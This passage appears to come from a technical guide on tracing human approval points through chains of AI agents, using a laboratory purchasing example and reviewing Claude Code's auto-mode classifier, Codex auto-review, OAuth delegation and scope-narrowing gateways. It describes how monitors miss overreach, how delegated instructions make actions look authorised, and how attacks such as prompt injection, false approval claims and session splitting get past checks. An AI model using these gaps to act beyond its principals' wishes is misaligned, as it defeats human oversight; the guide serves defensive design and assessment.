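Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, did try a score between 0 and 1, which they calculate from what agents do. They count the tasks an agent carries out, the share it created itself (its initiative rate) and the share on which it consulted someone else (its consultation rate). The score is

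*w*₁ × (initiative rate) + *w*₂ × (1 − consultation rate)

where the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to 1.

In the purchasing run, P gave N one task, and N turned it into 38 orders without consulting anyone. Counting all 39 as tasks, N's initiative rate is 38/39, or 0.97, and its consultation rate is zero. With equal weights, N scores 0.99. If four of the orders had been over €500 and N had asked about each, its score would have dropped only to 0.94, even if those four accounted for most of the money. Because every task counts equally, many small orders can outweigh the few important ones.

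Measuring autonomy by working time has a similar weakness. Anthropic tracks how long Claude Code works before it stops, but calls this an imperfect proxy for autonomy, partly because subagents let more work happen at once. If P ran its stock counters at the same time instead of in sequence, it would finish sooner without consulting the manager any more often.

Trumpler and colleagues tested their score on a simulated supply chain in which four agents ran a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer. They wrote five versions of the agents' instructions, modelled on L1 to L5. The L1 version told the agent that the user should be in charge at all times, and the L5 version told it to work independently. They varied the instructions for one company at a time and ran each combination twelve times, for 240 runs in total.

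The scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97, but most were near the top, with an average of 0.83. Trumpler and colleagues concede that instructions may not fully control an agent's autonomy and that the narrow spread suggests their setup wasn't very sensitive. The formula may also have narrowed the spread, because with equal weights, an agent that created nearly all its own tasks and consulted someone on every one of them would still score almost 0.5.

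The "user" in these runs was a short piece of code that approved every request. This kept the user's answers from influencing the results, but it also means the score counts a request that no one read the same as one that a manager considered carefully. To use the score for N, a rater would have to count requests that reached the manager separately from those that P answered.

The experiment also bears on a common form of evidence, instructions that tell the agent when to ask, which raters are likely to see more often than any score. If N's €500 rule exists only in its instructions, it is weak evidence for an L4 rating. A check in the ordering software that blocks larger orders until an answer arrives would be much better evidence.

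## Finding where a human approves

N counts as L4 toward the manager only if its requests for large orders must reach the manager. To check for such requirements across a whole chain, a rater has to find the chain's approval points, where work stops until a person or a system approves it, and identify which of them need a person's approval.

It works better to trace each effect (an important change outside the chain, such as a payment or a deletion) back up the chain to a person than to start from the top. A rater who starts from the top will soon find the manager's review of P's plan and may look no further.

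### From an effect back to a person

For each effect on the drawing, the rater can take these steps:

1. Identify the action that caused the effect and the party that took it.
2. Check whether the work had to stop before that action until someone or something approved it.
3. If it did, find out who could answer. If only a person could, the trace ends there. If a machine could, note the machine and continue.
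4. Move up one link, to the point where the caller handed over the task, and repeat the check.
5. On reaching a person who could have said no, write down what that person saw and what the agents decided afterwards.

The rater follows the chain of delegation back in time, so the first person they find whose approval the work had to wait for was the last to give it. The rater continues past a dashboard or a stop button, because the work carries on whether or not anyone is looking. They also continue past a request that the software answers by itself after a delay.

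One of N's orders was €450 for gloves. Z paid for it on N's instruction, and Z never requests approval. N placed the order without pausing for approval because it was under €500. P started N without returning to the manager. Before that, the manager reviewed P's plan and could have rejected it, so the trace ends at that review. The trace for each of the other 37 orders ends there too.

The manager approved the plan before P started the stock counters, so nobody yet knew what the laboratories lacked. The plan could include counting the stock and buying what was missing, but it couldn't list the items, quantities or prices.

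Some traces pass through other organisations. The trace from Y's freight booking, for example, runs back through X and N to P and the manager. If someone at the supplier also approved the shipment, the rater should record that approval separately, because that person answers to the supplier.

An approval can also go out of date. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a message that is waiting to go out when the recipient's contact details change or the approver withdraws consent. If N were still ordering a week after the manager's review, and one laboratory had since closed, the plan would be a poor guide to what the manager now wanted. The rater should therefore note when each approval happened as well as what it covered.

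*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a fresh check at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry, and warns against treating another agent's output as proof of authorisation. By that standard, if P tells N that the manager has agreed, that is only a claim that an approval point exists further up the chain, and the rater can check whether it does.

### What the person said yes to

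A plan is only one of the things a person might approve.

| What the person approves | What the person sees | What the agents still decide |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Their own request, perhaps with a budget | Everything else, including whether to delegate |
| The plan | The intended steps | Whatever the plan doesn't spell out or couldn't yet know |
| The start of a subagent | Its name, and sometimes its instructions | How it does the work and, if it can delegate, whom it calls |
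| A single action | The exact command, order or message | How many more such actions to propose |
| A standing rule | A description of a class of actions | Which of those actions to take, how often and when |

Setting a goal hardly counts as approval, since the person hasn't reviewed anything. But if nobody approved anything later, the trace has to end at the person who set the goal.

Approving a subagent does not necessarily mean approving what it is told to do. In Claude Code, a user can ensure that a particular subagent runs by mentioning it by name, but according to Anthropic, Claude still writes the subagent's instructions.

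*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that the American legal rule for human agents who appoint subagents depends on whether the agent had actual or apparent authority to make the appointment. The rule doesn't govern AI agents, because they aren't agents in law. The paper proposes that organisations state in advance, in a legal instrument, whether an AI agent may delegate and within what scope. In practice, a person would approve a standing rule for starting subagents before any subagent exists.

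Approval of a single action leaves the least undecided. Codex offers an especially narrow form. After a machine reviewer refuses an action, the user can select it from a list of recent refusals and approve one retry. OpenAI's *Auto-review* specifies that the approval covers only that exact action and that the reviewer may still refuse it.

Even so, a person who sees actions one at a time may lose track of the total. A manager approving €450 orders one by one might not notice that the latest was the thirty-eighth, or that N had already bought the same gloves for another laboratory. The approval channel also matters. *Law at the Speed of AI* says that approval through a chat application such as Slack may be adequate for a low-risk act inside one organisation, but is probably inadequate when the risk is high or several parties are involved.

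Standing rules vary in how much they approve. N's permission to place orders up to €500 is at least limited to one activity and a maximum amount. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with the word "python". Python is a general programming language, so that rule approves almost anything. One user's settings allowed Codex to start another copy of itself without its usual restrictions. OpenAI recommends rules that name a precise command, such as one that runs a project's tests.

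The person who wrote a standing rule may not be the person who set the task. N's developer could have written the €500 limit months earlier, and the manager might never have heard of it. The rater should record who wrote each rule and when, and whether the person at the top of the chain knew about it.

### When a subagent needs permission

The product's settings determine whether an action needs approval. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has a sandbox, which limits what it can do, and an approval policy, which determines when it must ask. In a common configuration, Codex edits files and runs commands in the project folder without asking, but asks before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. A subagent that stays within those limits needs no human approval, however many files it changes.

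For connected applications, Codex always requests approval before calling a tool whose own description labels it as destructive. A rater would need to check how N's ordering tool is labelled before assuming that calling it triggers a request.

If a subagent does need permission, Codex and Claude Code handle the request in similar ways.

| Situation | Codex, documentation of June 2026 | Claude Code, documentation of July 2026 |
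|---|---|---|
| A user is present | The request can appear while the user is looking at another thread, with a label showing where it came from | The request appears in the main session; for a background subagent, it names the subagent |
| Nobody can answer | The action fails and Codex reports the error to the parent workflow | In a mode called dontAsk, Claude Code refuses the action |
| The user has switched off approvals for the parent | Subagents start with the same choice, even if their own files set another | Subagents inherit the mode and cannot override it |

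The labels help because a request from an unfamiliar subagent is hard to judge without its context. In Codex's command-line version, the user can open the thread a request came from before answering it.

Claude Code's background subagents work while the user does something else. Before version 2.1.186, Claude Code automatically refused any action by these subagents that needed a permission prompt. It now shows the prompt, and the user can refuse one action without stopping the subagent. Since version 2.1.198, subagents run in the background by default. The same subagent could therefore have a human approval point in one version and none in another, although the older version would have blocked the action.

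A permission prompt lets the person answer only yes or no. Claude Code has a separate tool for asking the user open questions, but subagents can't use it. If N ran in Claude Code, it could ask the manager to allow an order, but it would have to go through P to ask which brand to buy.

In three of Claude Code's modes, the parent agent's setting overrides the one in a subagent's file. One mode accepts file edits automatically, one skips nearly all permission prompts, and one, auto mode, has a machine reviewer decide. A subagent whose file calls for normal prompts can therefore run with almost none. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* warns about the mode that skips prompts, because subagents may have different instructions from the main agent and behave in less constrained ways.

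Even there, rules that forbid a tool still apply, as do rules that explicitly require Claude Code to ask before using one. A rule requiring it to ask before using N's ordering tool would keep a person involved in every order, as long as someone was there to answer.

Developers who build their own applications on Anthropic's software can write a function that shows requests to a person. The software consults this function last, after its other rules and the permission mode. In the mode that skips prompts, the software has already approved most actions by then, so Anthropic warns developers that their function will run for only a few calls. A rater who found the function in the code and counted it as a human approval point would be wrong. A developer who wants to check every action should use a hook, which runs first.

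When no user is present, as in an overnight job, an action that needs a person's permission should fail. Any action that went through must have been within limits someone set beforehand, or a machine must have approved it. No person approved any single action during the run, so the trace ends with whoever set those limits or started the job.

### When the parent agent says yes

In Claude Code's agent teams feature, one session leads several others. Anthropic describes the feature as experimental and leaves it off by default. Osmani writes in *Claude Code Swarms* that the user can require a team member to plan before doing risky work. The member then has read-only access until the lead agent approves its plan. WorkBuddy's *agent teams* describes the same arrangement in another product, where the lead can also reject a plan with comments for the member to revise it.

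The lead's approval of a member's plan can be a useful check, since the lead knows about the rest of the job and may notice that two members plan to change the same file. But no person has to see the plan. The lead may also know less than its role suggests. In WorkBuddy's Delegate Mode, the lead can't read files or run commands, so it has to judge a plan by the member's description or by what other agents report. In a trace, the rater should note the lead's approval and keep looking further up the delegation chain for a human's approval.

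In Anthropic's Claude Code, a subagent follows directions from the agent that started it, but no agent's message counts as the user's approval of a pending permission prompt. The effect of P's yes therefore depends on where N's €500 rule is set. If the rule is only in N's instructions, P can answer N's request, because no permission prompt is involved. If the permission system enforces the rule, P's yes has no effect on the prompt.

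### When a machine reviewer says yes

A machine reviewer is a model that grants or refuses approvals in place of a person. Anthropic and OpenAI each offer one for their coding agents and have published test results.

According to Anthropic's 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of permission prompts, and people who approve so many tend to stop paying attention. In auto mode, a separate model called a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. Harmless steps such as reading a file and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. The classifier checks the rest, including web requests, most commands and the starting of subagents. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders them.

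The classifier compares the agent's actions with the user's messages and treats anything the user didn't ask for as unauthorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to remove old branches (a branch is a separate line of work on a piece of software), and the agent prepares to delete branches on a shared server. The classifier should block this because the request is vague and the deletion can't be undone.

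Delegation makes that comparison harder. Inside a subagent, the delegating agent's instruction appears where the user's message would normally be, so, as Anthropic explains, "tasks look fully authorized". Suppose the manager asked for gloves, but P told N to buy gloves and a centrifuge. A reviewer that saw only N's conversation would find an instruction to buy a centrifuge and a matching order.

Anthropic therefore runs the classifier at both ends of a handoff. When an agent delegates, the classifier can still distinguish the agent's choice from the user's request, and it can block the handoff. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did, in case something it read misled it. This second check can only attach a warning to the results. Any order would already have gone out by then, so an effect has to be stopped when the agent delegates or when the subagent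 tries to act. In a longer chain, the rater should ask whether the classifier at a lower handoff can still compare the task with the user's own words, or only with the instruction from the agent above.

If the classifier refuses an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user what to do. If no user is present, it ends the run.

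Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Because that sample is small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

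Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all prompts, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully. It does not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. But Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so a rater can't assume that a Claude Code user sees permission prompts.

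In OpenAI's version, auto-review, a second Codex agent handles requests that would otherwise interrupt the user. It reads each request and a short record of the work, then approves or refuses. It refuses the most dangerous actions outright and allows other high-risk actions only if it finds enough authorisation from the user. If the review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

Trębacz and colleagues favour a separate agent for approvals because developers optimise the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether a particular action should run. Separating that decision also makes the approval policy easier to test and improve. The argument applies equally to approval by a parent agent, since P is trying to get the laboratories restocked and has some of the same pressure to say yes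 to N.

Illustrative figures from OpenAI show how few of Codex's requests reach a person. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of those refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted someone for all 720.

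Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial test cases in which agents overstepped their instructions. This result isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, which came from real cases. Trębacz and colleagues say auto-review doesn't guarantee security and isn't designed to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### Whether a machine's yes counts as human approval

There is a reasonable case for counting an automated reviewer's approval as a human's. A person chose to use the reviewer and accepted its policy, much as a company lets a purchasing officer approve orders on a director's behalf. The person it replaces may not have added much, given how many prompts people accept, and too many requests can make human approval almost automatic. In a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved, auto-review approved 99.1%. If the realistic alternative is a user who turns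 off every prompt, a machine that examines each request is clearly better.

But that 99.1% measures agreement only on requests that people had accepted. Approval matters mostly for the requests a person would refuse, and the best evidence on those is Anthropic's 17% miss rate. In most of its misses, the classifier correctly identified what the action would do but was wrong about whether the user wanted it. A person asked about their own wishes doesn't have to infer them from earlier messages. Unlike the classifier, the purchasing officer can also explain the decision later and be held responsible for it.

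The second argument is stronger for rating human control. The person has approved a standing rule that lets a machine decide, and the trace should record the approval as a standing rule. The machine's decisions, like P's answers to N, don't count toward the human level, though a rater can still credit the machine reviewer as a safety measure.

OpenAI accurately calls auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the agent can reach the same files and networks as before. But the swap can increase the agent's autonomy. If N's large orders used to wait for the manager and now wait for a machine reviewer, N moves from L4 to L5 toward the manager for every order the machine may approve.

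The few requests that still reach a person are also a poor sample. In OpenAI's figures, the machine had already refused all three that did. A user who looked only at those would learn nothing about the 713 it approved, where any mistaken approvals would be.

### What the EU AI Act asks

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), this includes being able to notice anomalies, resist over-reliance on the system, interpret its outputs, and override or reverse them. The paper also observes that when agents ask their users for approval, the distinction between user and overseer becomes less clear. The manager, for example, wants the supplies and is also the only person with a chance to refuse the plan.

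*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that Article 14 assumes people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and can halt or reverse what it does. Both assumptions are doubtful for many agents, and more so when agents delegate. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out that the article was written for a fairly bounded system, whereas a chain of agents produces intermediate outputs that are never shown to a person.

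Hiring is one high-risk use. Suppose an agent asks three subagents to screen job applications, and a recruiter approves the shortlist they produce. The recruiter has reviewed the final output, but the decisions to reject the other applicants were intermediate outputs. If the recruiter never saw those decisions, approving the shortlist did not check them.

Nannini and colleagues find no validated method for judging whether oversight remains adequate across such a chain. They leave open whether Article 14 allows people to supervise through later audits or whether the EU would have to amend it. But they argue that to show compliance, providers need records of people exercising authority over individual actions, not just a document describing the oversight design. A trace that ends at an early plan would show that such records are missing.

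The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An EU amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 set new start dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, *The National Law Review* reported that month. The purchasing chain is probably not high-risk in any case. Nannini and colleagues, writing in April 2026, place payment agents in that category only if the agents assess people's creditworthiness.

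Whatever the legal category, someone has to keep oversight consistent along the whole chain. The operator of the orchestration software is best placed to do this, because it can see the handoffs and decide which requests must reach a person. In the purchasing chain, that operator is the organisation that runs P. It can make P forward N's large orders to the manager, but it has no such control over what X asks of Y.

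### One plan, 38 orders

The complete trace for the purchasing run is short.

| Effect | Did the work have to stop just before it? | Last person known to have had a chance to refuse | What that person saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 orders, €17,100 in total | No, because no order exceeded €500 | Manager | The plan and the budget |
| Payments for those orders | No, because Z pays what N states | Manager | The plan and the budget |
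| Shipments and freight bookings | Unknown | Manager; the supplier's or broker's staff may have had a later chance | The plan and the budget |

The manager approved one plan, but no person approved any of the 38 orders. Reporting that "the manager approves purchases" would therefore be wrong, even though P stopped for the manager and N had an approval rule.

The arrangement may still be sensible. The manager set a budget, the orders stayed within it, and many organisations let employees make small purchases without asking. But the manager gave up the chance to notice a mistake in the details. If S1 had overlooked a full cupboard, N would have bought supplies the laboratory already had, in orders too small to trigger a request.

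Lowering N's limit to €400 would catch orders like the €450 one for gloves, but it could send the manager dozens of requests, each covering only a small part of the job. It would probably be better to add a single approval after the stock counters report and before N starts buying. P would stop and show the manager the full shopping list for all three laboratories, with items and quantities, while it could still be changed.

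## Keeping limits and approvals in force further down the chain

Suppose the manager approves a full shopping list before N starts buying. The list protects the manager only if something prevents N from ordering anything else. N works from whatever P tells it, so it may never see the list. So a rater who finds an approval also needs to check whether its limits still apply to the agent that finally acts.

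P can repeat the limits in its message to N, but N may misread or ignore them. A limit is more dependable if software outside the agents checks each action against it.

### Narrowing authority at each handoff

A delegate's role sets the most that an agent of its kind may ever do. Scope narrowing gives the delegate only the authority that both its role and its caller's authority include, so it never holds more authority than its caller and usually holds less.

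| Agent | What its caller holds | What its role allows | What it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Read stock records, read staff records, place orders, pay invoices | Read stock records, place orders, pay invoices, book travel | Read stock records, place orders, pay invoices |
| S1 | Read stock records, place orders, pay invoices | Read stock records | Read stock records |
| N | Read stock records, place orders, pay invoices | Place orders, pay invoices, edit the supplier list | Place orders, pay invoices |

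P's role allows it to book travel, but it can't because the manager can't. N can't edit the supplier list because P can't. No agent below P can read staff records, whatever its role allows, because P never received that permission.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, writes the rule as

S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the delegate, pᵢ₋₁ is its caller and S is a scope. A scope has four parts: the permitted resources (R), the permitted types of action (A), the permitted classes of data (D) and the forbidden combinations of actions (X). The symbol ⊓ combines two scopes like this:

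S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The delegate keeps only the resources, actions and data that appear in both scopes, but it inherits every forbidden combination from either one. Combinations are forbidden because two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that may read confidential documents and send external email can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. Delegation can add bans but not remove them, so a subagent is bound by every ban that applies to its caller.

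Software outside the agents calculates the overlap, so neither P nor N can give itself more authority. As a side effect, P must be allowed to place orders even if it never buys anything, because N can't receive a permission that P lacks. The root agent therefore holds every permission that any agent below it needs.

The result also depends on how carefully the roles are defined. If N's role allowed everything P could do, N would receive all of P's authority despite the rule.

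### Six ceilings on what a chain can do

Some limits are quantities, such as the number of payments a chain may make. Muruaga handles these with a delegation budget, a set of six ceilings that the software fixes when a session starts and that the agents can't renegotiate.

| Ceiling | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation depth | How many times agents may hand the task on | N may not start subagents |
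| Cumulative blast radius | The total damage the chain's actions could do, on a scoring system | N may not touch the main customer database |
| Irreversible effects | Actions that no one can undo | The chain may make at most 40 payments |
| Sensitivity class | The most sensitive data within reach | Stock records but not medical records |
| Cross-domain composition | Combining actions from separate areas | N may not combine purchasing with payroll |
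| Compute cost | Spending on computation | The agents may use €50 of computing |

Each handoff can keep or lower a ceiling, but not raise it. Whatever the chain has already used also counts against the delegate's ceiling. If the chain may make 40 payments and has made 10 before a delegate starts, that delegate can make at most 30. Muruaga proves from these rules that the resources available can't grow from one delegate to the next.

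Limits don't have to shrink at each handoff. Muruaga suggests lowering the blast-radius ceiling to 70% of its previous value each time. If the manager's ceiling were 1, P's would be 0.7 and N's 0.49. In Muruaga's illustrative scores, sending an external email counts as 0.78, so N couldn't email a supplier. An organisation has to fit the scores and ceilings to its own work, or they will block the job it wants done.

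The proof covers a single line of delegates, not a chain that branches. P could start two buyers, each with a limit of €20,000, and together they could spend €40,000 without either exceeding its caller's authority. To prevent this, the software must keep one total for the whole tree. It must also handle simultaneous requests one at a time, or it could approve two orders that both rely on the same last €500.

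None of the six ceilings is a spending limit. Muruaga's system checks the type of each action and leaves its details, such as the amount of a purchase, to other software. The ordering system would therefore still have to enforce N's €500 limit.

### Delegating with conditions

A caller can attach different terms to a handoff. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) distinguish six types of delegation, an idea they borrow from contract law.

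| Type | What the delegate may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Anything the delegator may do | P acts with all the manager's authority, including access to staff records |
| Scoped | Only certain actions, or actions on certain resources | N may order laboratory supplies but not furniture |
| Conditional | Act only while a condition holds | N may order only from inside the company's network |
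| Depth-bounded | Pass the authority on a fixed number of times | P may delegate to N, but N may not delegate further |
| Temporal | Act only during a set period | N may order until six o'clock today |
| Group | Act only if several people authorise it | N may order once two of the three laboratory heads agree |

Temporal delegation is a special case of conditional delegation, and a caller can combine several types of delegation. For example, a caller might let N order laboratory supplies, but only from inside the network and only until six o'clock.

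A rater can write the type beside each arrow on the drawing. "Full" deserves attention wherever it appears, because it leaves the delegate's role as the only limit. "Scoped" also needs some checking, because the software must be able to determine which of two scopes is narrower. This is easy with folders, where one sits inside another, but harder with categories such as "cleaning products" and "laboratory supplies". Ibrahim and Li leave such orderings to each organisation.

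### What a service can learn from a token

Z pays for an order only when asked, so it needs a way to tell who is asking and on whose behalf. Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a person without their password. The program presents a token, a piece of data specifying what the program may do. An authorisation server issues the tokens.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), the internet standard RFC 8693, explains how a program can exchange one token for another, for instance to call a further service, using either impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, N's token would identify only the manager, and Z's records would look as though the manager had made all 38 payments directly. With delegation, the token identifies the manager and also names N as the current actor, in a field called "act". The organisation's settings determine which kind the server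 issues, so a rater should look at an actual token.

The "act" field can contain nested earlier actors, so N's token could also name P. But *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) states that those earlier actors "remain informational only". Under the standard, Z may record that P was involved but may not consider P when deciding whether to grant access. If the company discovered that an attacker controlled P, Z could not refuse N on the basis of the nested name.

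The nested names also don't show what limits each caller set. The standard allows a server to issue a narrower token at each exchange but doesn't require it to, so the names are evidence of who took part in a chain but not that anyone's authority shrank along the way.

### What the June 2026 draft would add

A proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, would fill some of these gaps. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a record of each handoff to the token. The authorisation server signs this record, which identifies the caller, the delegate and the time. The caller can sign it too, which makes it harder for the caller to deny the handoff later or for a compromised server to invent one.

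In the purchasing chain, a handoff would go as follows:

1. P asks the server for a token for N and states what N should be able to do.
2. The server checks that P's token is still valid and permits delegation, that N is genuine, and that the request stays within P's own scope.
3. If the server's rules call for a person, P opens a web page on which the manager can see who N is and what it would receive. The manager approves or refuses.
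4. The server signs a record of the handoff and issues N's token with the record inside.

The manager's review in step 3 would be a human approval point attached to the handoff. Liu and colleagues recommend one when a user's task goes to a new agent, crosses into another organisation, or involves high-risk operations such as financial transactions. But the server may skip the review if the user has already given a standing authorisation that covers the handoff. N handles money, but a standing authorisation might also cover the handoff to it. The draft leaves the server to determine which takes precedence, so a rater needs to see the server's rules. Even if the manager approved the handoff, N could then place any number of orders without further review.

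The draft requires each handoff to keep the scope the same or narrow it, but recording each handoff's limits is optional. In the simplest version, Z would see a signed list of who delegated to whom and the final scope, but not the earlier scopes. The draft covers only chains that run in a single line, and leaves for later any arrangement in which two branches meet again at the same agent.

In July 2026 the draft was still in its first version, and the IETF listed it as an individual submission, which means no working group had adopted it. It expires on 8 December 2026 unless a new version replaces it, and the IETF asks readers to treat all such drafts as work in progress. Other proposals compete with it, including the one by Prasad and colleagues. A rater shouldn't assume that a product supports any of these proposals.

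### Thirty-eight permitted orders

Everything so far restricts what N is permitted to do, which can be very narrow without lowering its autonomy. In the purchasing run, N never exceeded its €500 limit but still placed 38 orders without being asked.

Checking actions individually can't solve this. Muruaga's system, for example, scores each action for irreversibility, potential damage and data sensitivity, and requires approval if the weighted total exceeds a threshold. A €450 order for gloves would probably score low, and so would each of the next 37, because the system scores every order separately. Its budgets do accumulate, but a chain that reaches a ceiling simply halts.

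A limit on the running total would require the manager's approval at intervals. Suppose N must get approval from the manager before any order that would bring its total spending to or past the next multiple of €2,000. If every order costs €450, N can place four for €1,800. The fifth would bring the total to €2,250, so N stops and asks. It stops again before orders 9, 14, 18, 23, 27, 32 and 36.

That makes eight approvals for the same €17,100. The count would be the same if the orders varied in size, because there are eight multiples of €2,000 below €17,100 and no order of €500 or less can cross two of them at once. N can place less than €2,000 of unapproved orders between one approval and the next.

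Each stop costs time. The table assumes that the manager takes 15 minutes to answer.

| N stops at every | Approvals for €17,100 | Time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 38 | 9 hours 30 minutes |
| €1,000 | 17 | 4 hours 15 minutes |
| €2,000 | 8 | 2 hours |
| €5,000 | 3 | 45 minutes |
| €10,000 | 1 | 15 minutes |

At each stop, the manager should see the order N wants to place and everything N has bought since the last stop. The manager could then notice that two laboratories had received the same gloves. The stop comes too late to prevent earlier purchases, so it works best combined with approval of the shopping list before N starts.

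The repair fails if P may answer in the manager's place, or if N can reset the count. Muruaga's system keeps history for only one session, and in one of Muruaga's tests an attack succeeded because the attacker split it across two sessions. If P could restart N with a total of zero, N could spend almost €2,000 each time without reaching a stop. The count therefore has to cover the manager's whole task and continue however many times P starts a buyer.

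### Lost conditions

Suppose the manager amends the plan to require that all gloves be latex-free, because a technician is allergic. P tells N to buy gloves, and N orders latex ones. N has stayed within its scope and budget, and the running total is correct.

Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, describes how a person's consent becomes less specific and less valid as agents pass a task along. Later agents can't see the conditions that came with the original consent, circumstances change over time, and vague wording grows vaguer as each agent interprets it. In one example, a resident asks a household robot to keep the house tidy. That robot delegates the kitchen to a second robot, which has a third dispose of expired items. Each interpretation is reasonable, but most people who ask for a tidy house haven't agreed to have their belongings thrown away.

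The paper is about robots and is entirely conceptual, so it doesn't measure how often this happens. A rater can check for it by comparing what the person approved with each message from one agent to the next. If "latex-free" appears in the manager's plan but not in P's message to N, the condition has been lost, even if N happened to buy the right gloves.

The easiest remedy is to store the conditions outside the messages, where software can check every order against them. Haklidir proposes a record of who consented, to which actions, where, for how long and with what exclusions. The record also states whether the agent may delegate at all, and the default is no. Such checks should add little delay, but they only work for conditions that software can test. For example, software can enforce a rule against latex if the supplier's catalogue lists materials, but it can't check an order against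 a request to "buy sensibly".

For everything else, someone has to ask the person again. Haklidir suggests a score for deciding when:

Γ = α × (irreversibility) + β × (time since consent) + γ × (depth of delegation) + λ × (ambiguity)

Each of the four quantities runs from 0 to 1, and the weights α, β, γ and λ add up to 1. In the worked example, a patient agrees to "daily care" from a robot nurse. Three hours and two further handoffs later, a bedside robot is about to give the patient medicine. The example rates irreversibility at 0.6, time at 0.375, depth at 0.6 and ambiguity at 0.3. With a weight of 0.4 on irreversibility and 0.2 on each of the others, the score is

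0.24 + 0.075 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.495

This is above the example's threshold of 0.45, so the robot must ask the patient. The score would have been 0.42 if the robot had given the medicine immediately, and 0.415 if the patient had dealt with the bedside robot directly, so neither the delay nor the extra handoffs alone would have required it to ask. The numbers are illustrative, and an organisation would have to find its own. For irreversible actions, Haklidir requires fresh consent whatever the score.

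Asking again takes as long as the person takes to reply. If the manager has gone home, N may wait until morning.

### Requests mistaken for permission

N might receive a message from P saying that the manager has approved a €5,000 centrifuge. P could be right, but it could also have misunderstood the manager or read a web page where an attacker had hidden instructions (prompt injection). If N treats the message as proof and places the order, the €500 limit has failed although nobody changed it.

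In the logs, this failure appears as a large order that follows a message but has no recorded approval. A rater can also test for it by connecting N to a dummy ordering system and sending N a false claim of approval.

The remedy is to authorise the action again at each step. Muruaga puts a gateway between the agents and their tools, and the gateway treats every message from an agent as data, never as authorisation. A high-impact action needs a separate approval token that works once, for one exact action in one session. A token for buying €450 of gloves can't be used to buy a centrifuge. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) similarly have a delegate inherit its caller's approval requirements, so if P needs a person's approval for large purchases, N does too.

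To test the gateway, Muruaga simulated an agent under an attacker's control by inserting the attacker's action into its work. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a public set of tests for such attacks. Attempts to send data or money out succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without protection, depending on the setting, and in none with the gateway. The success rate of destructive attacks fell from 38.6% to 4.0%.

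The gateway was less effective against attacks that needed only one action the agent was already allowed to take. In another set of tests, 60.4% of attacks meant to cause direct harm succeeded for that reason. An unwanted €450 order would get through in the same way. Muruaga designed, built and tested the system alone and used artificial tasks, so its performance in a real company is unknown.

The check took less than a quarter of a millisecond in 99% of cases, on an idle computer and without counting network time. But agents' completion of legitimate tasks fell by 8.6 percentage points when Muruaga simulated a person granting approvals, and by 13.9 when nobody could grant them. The simulated person didn't keep agents waiting, so in practice the longest delay would come from waiting for real people to give approval.

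### Stale permission

Suppose the manager withdraws P's access at ten o'clock. N has its own token, which lasts until eleven. Jones explains that under the token exchange standard, an exchange happens once and creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. An organisation can set up its system so that withdrawing the original token also cancels the tokens that came from it, but the standard doesn't require this. N may therefore be able to buy supplies for another hour.

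To find this failure, a rater can compare the time access was withdrawn with the times of later orders and payments. Withdrawing access on purpose during a trial run helps, because an ordinary run may never include a withdrawal.

One remedy is to issue tokens that expire quickly. An example token in the standard lasts one minute, which would limit the problem to a minute. But N would need about 40 tokens for 40 minutes' work, and it would have to stop if the authorisation server went down.

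Another approach is to look up the current permission before every action. Ibrahim and Li keep people, agents and delegations in a continually updated graph. An agent can open a folder only if an unbroken series of delegations connects it to a person who can open that folder, and if it has an active session in the right area. In their example, a user delegates to an agent for one hour, and the agent loses access when the hour ends or someone removes the session. For N, this would mean 38 lookups, one per order, each adding a short network delay.

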